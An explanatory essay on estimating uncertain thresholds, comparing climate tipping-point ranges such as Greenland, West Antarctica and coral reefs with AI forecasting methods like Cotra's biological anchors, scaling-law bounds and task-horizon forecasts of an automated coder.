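Models can also suggest a tipping point where none exists. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the simulated collapses of the Atlantic circulation are shifts between two stable states, because some may be temporary responses from which the circulation would recover. If a model run ends too soon, researchers cannot tell the two apart.

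### What observations can and cannot tell

Observations matter most where a change has already begun. The Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica rests on the seabed. At the time of the 2022 assessment, the line where it lifts off and begins to float was retreating by about a kilometre a year and was some 30 kilometres from a ridge beneath the ice. The bed slopes downward inland behind such a ridge, so once the line retreats past it, the line reaches thicker ice and the glacier loses ice faster, which causes further retreat. Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded that the glacier's eventual collapse may already be inevitable, and they could not rule out that West Antarctica had passed its threshold.

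Where no such retreat is visible, researchers look for early-warning signals. A system approaching a threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, such as a drought or an unusually warm year. Researchers have found signs of this slowing in western Greenland, in indirect records of the Atlantic circulation and across about three quarters of the Amazon.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024) that the historical record cannot supply a reliable date for a system's collapse, even if the system is approaching a threshold. They argued against estimating that date by extending the trend toward slower recovery to the year in which recovery would stop altogether.

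As *Predicting tipping points* also notes, studies of this kind assume that the system tips through a saddle-node bifurcation, the textbook case in which a stable state gradually weakens and then disappears. Recovery slows in a known pattern as the system approaches that point, which makes the extrapolation possible. But a random fluctuation or a rapid change in the driver can tip a system before its stable state disappears, and then the pattern gives the wrong date or no warning.

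Ben-Yami and colleagues also object to the data. Direct monitoring of the Atlantic circulation is so recent that researchers use sea-surface temperatures as a substitute, but other influences also affect those temperatures. The older records have gaps, and their coverage has changed over time. The method of filling the gaps can alter the fluctuations that researchers use to estimate stability, so an apparent loss of stability may partly reflect changes in how people took the measurements.

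An early-warning signal can be a reason to think that a threshold is closer than it was, but it doesn't let scientists convert the threshold's temperature range into a date when it will be crossed.

### How the estimates have moved

Around 2001, the IPCC considered large-scale shifts of this kind likely only above about 5 °C of warming. By 2019, its reports suggested that some could happen between 1 and 2 °C, as Timothy Lenton and colleagues pointed out in *Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against*.

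West Antarctica accounts for much of the change. The 2008 paper put the ice sheet's threshold at 3.5 to 5.5 °C above the preindustrial level. A 2018 assessment put it at 1 to 3 °C, and the 2019 article put it at 1 to 1.5 °C. The 2022 range of 1 to 3 °C lies entirely below the 2008 range. Between 2008 and 2022, scientists observed Thwaites Glacier and its neighbours retreating, and models began to show irreversible retreat at present levels of ocean warming.

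Other estimates have widened without moving much. The 2008 range for the Atlantic circulation was two degrees wide. The 2022 range, 1.4 to 8 °C, is more than three times as wide, but its central estimate still falls inside the old range. The Amazon's range was about 3.5 to 4.5 °C in a 2016 assessment and is now 2 to 6 °C. Greenland's has stayed at roughly 1 to 3 °C since 2016. More research has not steadily narrowed the ranges, and some of the early ones now look far too narrow.

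A published range does not guarantee that a threshold exists. The 2018 assessment gave the northern polar jet stream, a band of high-altitude wind, a threshold of 3 to 5 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues found no justification for that range and no proposed feedback that would sustain the change, and they dropped the jet stream from the list. They also dropped El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which the 2016 assessment had given a threshold of at least 3.5 °C.

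### The coral threshold

Warm-water corals may be the first tipping element to have crossed its threshold. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae they depend on, turn white and often die. The CMIP5 models do not represent reefs, so the threshold estimate comes from observed bleaching and projections based on it. The IPCC had projected that 70 to 90% of reefs would be lost at 1.5 °C of warming and nearly all by 2 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at 1.5 °C, with a range of 1 to 2 °C.

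The 2025 edition of the Global Tipping Points Report lowered the central estimate to about 1.2 °C. Warming was already near 1.4 °C, so the report concluded that reefs were passing their threshold. A review published in 2026 uses the same two figures. The report's conclusion depends heavily on the lower estimate, because warming was still slightly below the central estimate from 2022.

Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs are in decline but pointed to signs that corals can adapt, and thought some reefs could survive even at 2 °C. The 2022 assessment had also said that corals might adapt if warming were slower. It is also hard to set one threshold for all reefs because bleaching is a local process, so many reefs could die while others in cooler water survive. Reefs count as a single tipping element only because heat can bleach them over a thousand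 kilometres or more at about the same time.

The coral estimate will be easier to check than most. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expected a die-off to take about ten years, compared with thousands for an ice sheet. If most reefs are still healthy after another decade or two at this temperature, the estimated threshold was too low.

Warming has also reached the threshold ranges of systems other than corals. In 2022, at about 1.1 °C, it had entered five of the 16 ranges. Now, at 1.4 °C, it has also reached the lower end of the ranges for the Atlantic circulation and the southern edge of the boreal forest.

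### What the three numbers leave open

A minimum, a central and a maximum estimate do not specify a probability distribution. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call crossing a tipping point "possible" above the minimum estimate and "likely" above the central one, without attaching a percentage to either word. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but if the central estimate is the median, the probability of crossing at that temperature is only 50%.

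The same three numbers fit distributions of different shapes. Suppose the threshold for the Atlantic circulation certainly lies between 1.4 and 8 °C. If every temperature in that range is equally probable, the chance that the threshold lies below 2 °C is 9%. A triangular distribution that peaks at 4 °C gives 2%. A distribution with a median of 4 °C and the probability spread evenly on either side gives 12%. All three distributions are consistent with the published numbers, but the highest probability is more than five times the lowest.

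The ends of the range are just as ambiguous, since they could be absolute limits or leave a small probability outside. If the range for the Atlantic circulation covers 90% of the probability, with 5% beyond each end, there is a 5% chance that the threshold lies below 1.4 °C, about where warming is now. If the minimum is an absolute limit, that chance is zero. Greenland's published maximum of 3 °C is slightly below the top of one model's range, which suggests the team did not mean it as an absolute limit.

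The range also omits the chance that there is no threshold. The team separately rated their confidence that each candidate is a tipping element, but these ratings are not probabilities. They were unsure whether the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has a threshold, or even whether it would become wetter or drier. They still gave a threshold of 2.8 °C, with a range of 2 to 3.5 °C, for an abrupt greening. A reader who copies the numbers into a model without these doubts will treat the threshold as certain to exist.

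There is reason to take this possibility seriously, particularly for forests and reefs. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold in their response to a changing pressure. Variety within an ecosystem and its ability to adapt could make the response gradual. The evidence is not decisive, because long, reliable records of ecosystems are scarce and a threshold could easily go undetected in a short record. But most research on ecological tipping uses models, and a threshold in a model that was built to have one does not show that the real ecosystem has one.

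Finally, the 2022 ranges treat each element separately. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic circulation, for example, so the temperature at which the circulation collapses depends on how much of the ice has melted. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expected such interactions to lower the thresholds overall, but did not adjust their ranges. They called for a new expert survey to update one from 2009, in which participants gave probabilities.

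## How AI forecasters estimate the compute a capability requires

Climate scientists can look for past ice sheet collapses, but no machine has yet matched people across most work, so AI forecasters have to infer the compute this requires indirectly. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra inferred it from biology. Researchers at Epoch AI later used measurements of how language models improve with compute, and the AI Futures Project has used the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these methods use data, but their estimates of the threshold depend largely on the forecaster's judgement.

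### What Cotra estimated

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model, one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Cotra wrote the forecast at the request of her employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

She fixed the algorithms at their 2020 level and asked how much compute researchers would need if they had a few years to design the training run but could use only the methods of that time. She accounted separately for better algorithms, which lower that amount in later years. Her threshold distribution is therefore measured in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.

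Most of her estimates start from the human brain, which she estimated performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, to allow for 2020 designs being less efficient than the brain.

### Neural networks with short, medium and long horizons

The anchors that Cotra trusted most treat the transformative model as a much larger version of existing neural networks. The compute needed to train it is then a product:

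training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of training examples

The number of training examples a model needs depends on how many parameters it has. Networks in 2020 did a fairly constant amount of computation per parameter, and Cotra used that ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Measurements on existing networks suggested that the number of examples needed grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. For a model of this size, that is about two examples per parameter.

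Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed that the model has 3 billion parameters, that it runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per second (between a bee's brain and a mouse's), and that each training example takes one hour of experience. The formula gives about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

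Her largest source of uncertainty was the number of seconds of experience per example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for learning a profession.

Her argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave people that ability by selecting among brains over many generations, and each test took about a generation. Training might need tests of similar length. But developers can reward sensible intermediate steps without waiting for the final result, and a model may learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two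 minutes, although a game takes about 20.

A transformative model would probably learn some skills over horizons of seconds and others over horizons of years, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, the possible horizons rise in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds. A fixed share of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and the compute required is about 150,000 times higher.

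Cotra divided the range of horizon lengths into three hypotheses, each spanning a factor of 1,000. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to 32 years. For a horizon of one year, the central values multiply to 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴), or about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra used a distribution for each quantity instead of a single value, and got medians of 10³⁸ FLOP for the long horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium and 10³¹ for the short.

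### The genome, a human lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same brain-sized computation and long horizon but far fewer parameters. Cotra assumed 750 million parameters because the human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information. With a horizon of one to 32 years, the median estimate was 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might be able to search in a similar way.

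Cotra doubted that they could do so soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of times more computation than in existing networks. She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the genome sets the number of parameters, the video-game model would have cost only about $2 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, and she would have expected one to succeed at that price.

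The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain does from birth to the age of 32, which is about a billion seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about a tenth of that and was the largest training run of 2019. Cotra thought machines would need much more computation than a person does because they learn from far more data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and objects that a model has to learn. Cotra set her median estimate at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the brain's total, and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

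The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a brain that computed about as much as a roundworm's, which she put at 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at a time. This gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expected researchers to be more efficient than natural selection, because populations were larger than necessary and animals often succeeded through luck. But she left the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for what she had left out, such as the forerunners of neurons.

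### Weighting the anchors

Some of the distributions assigned noticeable probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if so little were enough, somebody would already have trained a transformative model and profited from it. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

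She then gave each hypothesis a probability of being roughly right about the minimum compute required.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
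| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

Cotra began with the hypothesis that requires the most compute. She thought there was a 90% chance that the compute of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the compute for the long-horizon network or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less compute, according to how plausible each seemed. She said readers could reasonably choose other numbers, such as 25% instead of 10% for the last row, or about one third instead of 80% for the long-horizon network or less.

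To combine the hypotheses, Cotra multiplies the probability that each gives to a requirement at or below some level of compute by that hypothesis's weight, then adds the results. If each hypothesis put all its probability at its own median, the cumulative probability would be 25% at 10³¹ FLOP, 35% at 3 × 10³³, 65% at 3 × 10³⁴ and 90% at 10⁴¹. Cotra's curve is smoother because the real distributions are wide and overlap. It never reaches 100% because all the anchors might be too low. Her forecast of dates assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

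In the simplified version, the overall median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Moving 25 percentage points of weight from the medium horizon to the short one would lower it by a factor of 3,000, to 10³¹ FLOP. Several researchers Cotra spoke to thought it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would use most of the training compute, which would justify such a shift.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

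Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the approach altogether. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who projected human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that such forecasts fail because nothing connects the amount of computation in brains or in evolution to the amount that engineers will need. He argued that the amount they need depends on the method, which nobody knows until shortly before it works. Yudkowsky still expected advanced AI earlier than Cotra did, as *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out.

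Cotra did have some evidence of a connection. One of her advisers, Paul Christiano, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used ten to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If AI is like those technologies, biology could indicate how much compute it requires to within several factors of ten. But the comparison covers only technologies that people had already learned to build, so it can't show when they will learn to build AI, which was central to Yudkowsky's objection.

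In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the anchors as limits on the compute required. If known methods would succeed with some enormous amount of compute, the requirement is at most that amount, because a new method would be worth adopting only if it needed less. On his blog, Cold Takes, he called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of for transformative AI.

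His reply works for the high end of the distribution. If the upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP holds, steadily growing compute would eventually be enough. But the requirement could still be 10²⁶ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and Cotra also published a median, which comes from her weights. Forecasts for the next few years depend mainly on the low end, which an upper limit doesn't constrain. The limit itself is only probable, since Cotra left a 10% chance that the requirement is higher.

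### How the anchors have fared since 2020

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander wrote that Cotra had been broadly right. AI had improved mainly because developers used more compute, as she had assumed, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced existing methods. Her largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. Epoch AI's later data put it at about 200%. When John Crox reran Davidson's version of the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

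That error also affects the compute requirement, because every anchor assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of less than four over five years. At 200% a year, it falls by a factor of 243, so a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 drops to about 10³² FLOP by 2025.

Alexander also thought that the choice of anchors made little difference. The most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle of the set, and removing all the others hardly changes the forecast. He acknowledged that this may have been luck.

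He considered the short horizon ruled out, because models could already do most tasks that take a person seconds and were doing more and more of those that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, not how long a task it can do. Developers have trained language models largely to predict the next word, a short-horizon task, and the models can do much longer ones. That is some evidence for the short horizon, although developers now train models on longer tasks too.

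Compute provides another check. Alexander's figures put the leading model of 2020 at about 10²³ FLOP and growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. Six years at that rate gives about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, measured in 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime median, and no model has sped up economic growth tenfold, so the lifetime anchor now deserves less weight than the 5% Cotra gave it. The other anchors have not yet been tested this way, because their medians are above the 2026 figure, by a factor of about 100 for the short horizon and far more for the rest.

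### An upper bound from scaling laws

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It uses scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its errors in predicting text. Some error always remains because people's writing is not fully predictable. The rest shrinks as compute grows, and measures how much the model's writing differs from a person's.

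One method uses a hypothetical expert judge who reads a text and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each word provides a little evidence, and the better the model, the less evidence each word provides. If each word from the model shifts the odds by 0.1% on average, the judge has to read about 4,600 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. A model that could pass for a person over the length of a whole project could presumably do the project. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

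This estimate is an upper bound because imitating people is harder than matching their competence. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which explains the approach, notes that a model can outperform people and still be easy to tell apart from them. A chess program is an example.

The compute estimate depends heavily on how long the forecaster requires the model to pass for a person. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute reduces the evidence per word that a model wrote the text by 30%. To make the judge read 46,000 words instead of 4,600 before identifying the model, a developer would need about three million times the compute. Researchers can measure the rate of reduction, but that doesn't determine whether transformative work requires 4,600 words or 46,000. The forecaster also has to assume that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to measure it, and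 that enough suitable training data exists.

Moving from the upper bound to a best estimate takes judgement, as it does with Karnofsky's limit. Barnett adjusted downward from the bound to a distribution centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI built an interactive forecast on the method and warned that the results did not represent the authors' overall views.

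### Task length as the threshold

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo belongs to, starts from what current models can do. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for each one. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

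The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern the automated coder, a threshold it defines as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate the effective compute this requires, the forecasters relate past time horizons to effective compute, choose the horizon an automated coder would need, and extend the trend to that horizon. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then.

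Kokotajlo first set the required 80% horizon at three years. In April 2026, he reduced it to one year because the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports this change along with several others, including new measurements and a faster assumed trend. Together they moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the time, he assumed that horizons were doubling every four months, so the lower requirement alone accounts for about half a year of this shift.

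As with warm-water corals, experts lowered the threshold as the driver approached it. That is reasonable if new evidence suggests that less is needed to cross it. However, reefs had visibly bleached at the lower temperature, and no company had replaced its programmers with an AI that had a one-year horizon. Kokotajlo revised his judgement of what programming requires after seeing a model that could do part of it.

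The shape of the trend matters even more than the end point. Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. Let one step be the increase in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, that the first doubling takes. If every doubling takes the same increase, the total is 11 steps. If each takes 10% less than the last, the total is about seven steps, and the horizon becomes infinite at ten. If each takes 10% more, the total is more than 18 steps. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how this increase changes from one doubling to the next. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), varying that parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

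In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. The group added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect once it had an automated coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

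In the simple version of the uplift method, the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes these programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Rising from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the automated coder corresponds to a 32-fold speedup instead, as in the full model, it takes only about four months longer. The choice of end point therefore affects the forecast much less than it does with time horizons.

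The starting point, the current speedup from AI, is harder to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speedup of 4 times. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a current speedup of 4 leads to an automated coder in about 13 months, and a speedup of 1.2 leads to one in 33 months.

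Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The group acknowledged that wanting to confirm their existing views might have influenced their choices, although they tried not to look at the results beforehand. Each member also chose their own weights for combining the methods, as Cotra had for her anchors.

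The two forecasts can be roughly compared in FLOP using 2020 algorithms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by mid-2028, the median date Kokotajlo gave in April for an automated coder. That is close to Cotra's median for the short horizon and less than a thousandth of her median for the medium horizon. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because an automated coder is a lesser achievement than a transformative model. But anyone who expects transformative AI soon after an automated coder is in effect giving the short horizon much more than 20% weight.

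### How the evidence compares with climate's

Geologists who find that Greenland probably lost its ice about 400,000 years ago are studying the same ice sheet and feedback that worry scientists today. AI forecasters have a less direct precedent in the human brain, the only known case of human-level intelligence, because it arose through natural selection and in living cells. The compute that evolution used may also understate what it would usually need, because anyone making the estimate lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however lucky it had to be.

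Scientists also have to agree on what to measure in the past event. For Greenland's collapse, they measure the temperature at the time, but for human intelligence they could count the computation in one lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) or in the whole of evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP). These figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and better measurements of neurons or roundworms would not show which one applies to machines. Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each, so her distribution is the most dependent on its author's judgement, even though many of its inputs, such as the size of the genome, are well measured.

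The Direct Approach and the time-horizon method depend more on data, because they extend measured trends. Ben-Yami and colleagues objected to similar extrapolations of climate tipping dates, where theory supplies the end point but the measurements are poor. AI forecasters have tested many models directly, and their trend is much clearer. Their end point is weaker, because no theory specifies how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete, or how long a model must be able to pass for a person.

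AI forecasters can learn more than climate scientists can from not having seen a threshold crossed. Cotra removed from her range the amounts of compute that companies had already used without producing transformative AI. A climate scientist can't remove every temperature below today's 1.4 °C from Greenland's range, because the ice sheet could already have passed its threshold and not show it for centuries. Cotra's step is valid only if somebody had tried to build transformative AI with that much compute and knew how.

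Cotra also made her judgement easier to inspect than climate scientists usually do. A reader who disagrees with her about the horizon can change the weights and recalculate the distribution. Armstrong McKay and colleagues did not publish how much weight they gave each ice-sheet model in their estimate for Greenland, so a reader who trusts one model more than the others can't work out how the estimate should change. Cotra also gave a probability that no amount of compute within her range would be enough, and the published climate ranges have no equivalent.

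## Combining an uncertain threshold with an uncertain trajectory

The weighted average used earlier for Greenland is a simple case of a general calculation, which climate scientists have applied to many tipping elements. Cotra applied the same calculation to transformative AI in 2020, and the largest error in her forecast was in the trajectory.

### The crossing probability as an integral

Let *d* be the highest level the driver reaches by the date in question and *θ* the threshold. A joint density *f*(*d*, *θ*) gives the relative probability of each pair of values. Adding up the pairs in which the driver reaches the threshold means integrating the density over that region:

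P(crossed) = ∬ *f*(*d*, *θ*) d*θ* d*d*, over all pairs with *d* ≥ *θ*

With the driver *d* on one axis and the threshold *θ* on the other, their joint density forms a hill. The crossing probability is the share of the hill's volume on the side of the diagonal *d* = *θ* where the driver is larger. Faster warming shifts the hill towards that side, and better knowledge of the threshold makes the hill narrower.

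If the driver and the threshold are independent, the density is the product of a density *g*(*d*) for the driver and one for the threshold. Integrating over the threshold first gives the cumulative probability *H*(*d*) that the threshold lies at or below *d*, which leaves:

P(crossed) = ∫ *g*(*d*) *H*(*d*) d*d*

This is the same weighted average in continuous form. When both distributions are normal, the gap between driver and threshold is also normal, and the integral reduces to:

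P(crossed) = Φ((mean driver − mean threshold) / √(σ² of driver + σ² of threshold))

Here σ is a standard deviation and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Few real cases are this simple, so researchers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random threshold and a random trajectory thousands of times and count how often the trajectory reaches the threshold.

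### Greenland under a 1.5 °C goal

Iseri and colleagues built their distribution for warming in 2100 from a distribution of climate sensitivity, which they assumed to be normal with a mean of 3.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. For each policy goal, they used an integrated assessment model to calculate warming in 2100 at four values of the sensitivity. The four points lay close to a straight line, and they used this line to convert the distribution of sensitivity into a distribution of warming. They then combined the warming distribution with the threshold distribution and integrated.

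The policymakers in the model do not know the true sensitivity, so they plan for 3.65 °C, which gives them a 66% chance of meeting their goal. If the true sensitivity is 3.0 °C, the world ends the century below the goal, and if it is 4.5 °C, the world misses it.

Rounded inputs approximately reproduce the published result. Suppose that warming in 2100 under the 1.5 °C goal is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.54 °C. Suppose also that the threshold follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a peak at 1.6 °C and a median of about 1.84 °C.

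| Warming in 2100 | Probability of this warming | Average chance that the threshold is lower | Contribution to crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 °C | 29% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 1.0 to 1.5 °C | 36% | 16% | 5.7 points |
| 1.5 to 2.0 °C | 26% | 43% | 11.1 points |
| Above 2.0 °C | 10% | 70% | 6.8 points |

The contributions add up to 24%, compared with the 24.8% that Iseri and colleagues reported. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 4 °C, the same warming outcomes give about 13%, compared with their 13.6%. The result is lower because the even spread puts less probability on thresholds between 1 and 2 °C, where most of the warming outcomes are.

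About three quarters of the 24% risk comes from outcomes in which the world warms by more than its goal of 1.5 °C. A government that could guarantee 1.5 °C would therefore face a much lower risk than one that only aims for it.

The contrast is even greater for Arctic summer sea ice. It no longer counts as a tipping element, but Iseri and colleagues calculated the chance of nearly ice-free Septembers in the same way. They used a normal threshold distribution centred on 2.45 °C with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C, and found a 2.7% chance under the 1.5 °C goal. If warming were certain to stop at exactly 1.5 °C, that distribution would give less than 0.01%, so nearly all of the 2.7% comes from the chance of missing the goal. James Screen and Daniel Williamson had earlier put the chance below 1 in 100,000, but their estimate was for 1.5 °C of warming, not for a goal that might be missed. The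 shape of the threshold distribution hardly matters here because the sea-ice range is narrow and symmetrical, and a uniform distribution gives 3.0%.

Iseri and colleagues compared the threshold with the temperature in 2100 rather than the peak temperature. Under the 1.5 °C goal, warming in their central case briefly reaches 1.6 °C around mid-century before declining. A calculation based on peak warming would count more crossings, but such a brief crossing may do the ice sheet little harm.

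### From one ice sheet to many tipping elements

Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) made the most complete calculation of this kind in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*. They ran a simple climate model, which turns emissions into global temperature, 5,000 times for each of five standard emissions scenarios. Each run extended to the year 2500 and used a different plausible set of climate parameters and a random threshold for each of the 16 tipping elements in Armstrong McKay and colleagues' assessment.

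To sample thresholds, the study treated the published minimum, central and maximum estimates as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, and used a program to pick the best fit from 17 types of curve. Some fits were poor. West Antarctica's curve reaches its 95th percentile at 2.3 °C instead of 3 °C, which makes tipping look too probable at temperatures between the two.

The main results are for SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario that warms the world by about 2.8 °C by 2100 and is the closest to current policies. The most cautious estimate of the probability of triggering a tipping element, averaged over all 16, is 62%, which is equivalent to expecting about ten of them to tip. The probability varies widely between elements: 96% for West Antarctica, 93% for Greenland, 44% for the Amazon, 39% for the Atlantic circulation and below 10% for the main East Antarctic ice sheet.

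These probabilities are based on the assumption that every threshold exists. They may also be slightly too high because the model includes some extremely high climate sensitivities. Its 95th percentile for sensitivity is 6.6 °C, compared with 5 °C in the IPCC's assessment.

Möller and colleagues considered a scenario that follows the policies of 2020 until 2100, by which time warming has peaked at about 3.3 °C, and then brings warming back to 1.5 °C. They estimated a 45% probability that at least one of four tipping elements would have shifted to its new state by 2300, with a range of 23% to 71% depending on how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

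Each element in their model has a state *x*, which is close to −1 when the element is intact and +1 when it has tipped. Warming pushes the state upwards:

rate of change of *x* = (−*x*³ + *x* + 0.385 × warming / threshold + push from other elements) / timescale

Without any warming, the first two terms return a slightly disturbed element to −1, and they can offset a push of up to 0.385. When warming equals the threshold, the push reaches 0.385 and the intact state stops being stable. The element then starts to move at a speed set by its timescale. If two elements have the same threshold, one with a timescale of 50 years moves 200 times as fast as one with a timescale of 10,000 years.

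The researchers tested 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions on nine temperature paths for each scenario. Each ice sheet had tipped by 2300 in fewer than 11% of cases, because ice sheets tip slowly. The Atlantic circulation and the Amazon account for most of the 45% probability that at least one of the four has tipped by then. That probability rises to 76% after 50,000 years.

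| Study | What counts as a crossing | Assumed trajectory | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iseri and colleagues | Warming in 2100 is above Greenland's threshold | Policy aims for 1.5 °C | 24.8% or 13.6% |
| Deutloff and colleagues | Average warming in 2400–2500 is above the threshold (mean of 16 elements) | Middle scenario, close to current policies | 62% |
| Möller and colleagues | At least one of four elements has tipped by 2300 | Policies of 2020 until 2100, then a return to 1.5 °C | 45% |

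The three figures estimate different risks. For Greenland, Deutloff and colleagues estimate a 93% chance that the climate ends up too warm for the ice sheet. Möller and colleagues start from the same published threshold range and estimate a less than 11% chance that the ice sheet has tipped within three centuries in a world that later cools.

### Cotra's projections and the dates they gave

Cotra projected effective compute from a developer's spending on the largest training run, the FLOP a dollar would buy, and the rate at which better algorithms would reduce the compute required. She expected spending to double about every two and a half years and capped it at about 1% of GDP. Combining these projections with her threshold distribution gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI.

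According to Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, John Crox found in 2025 that Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. Neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for developers running their largest training runs for longer, which added a little more growth. The large error was in projecting algorithmic progress.

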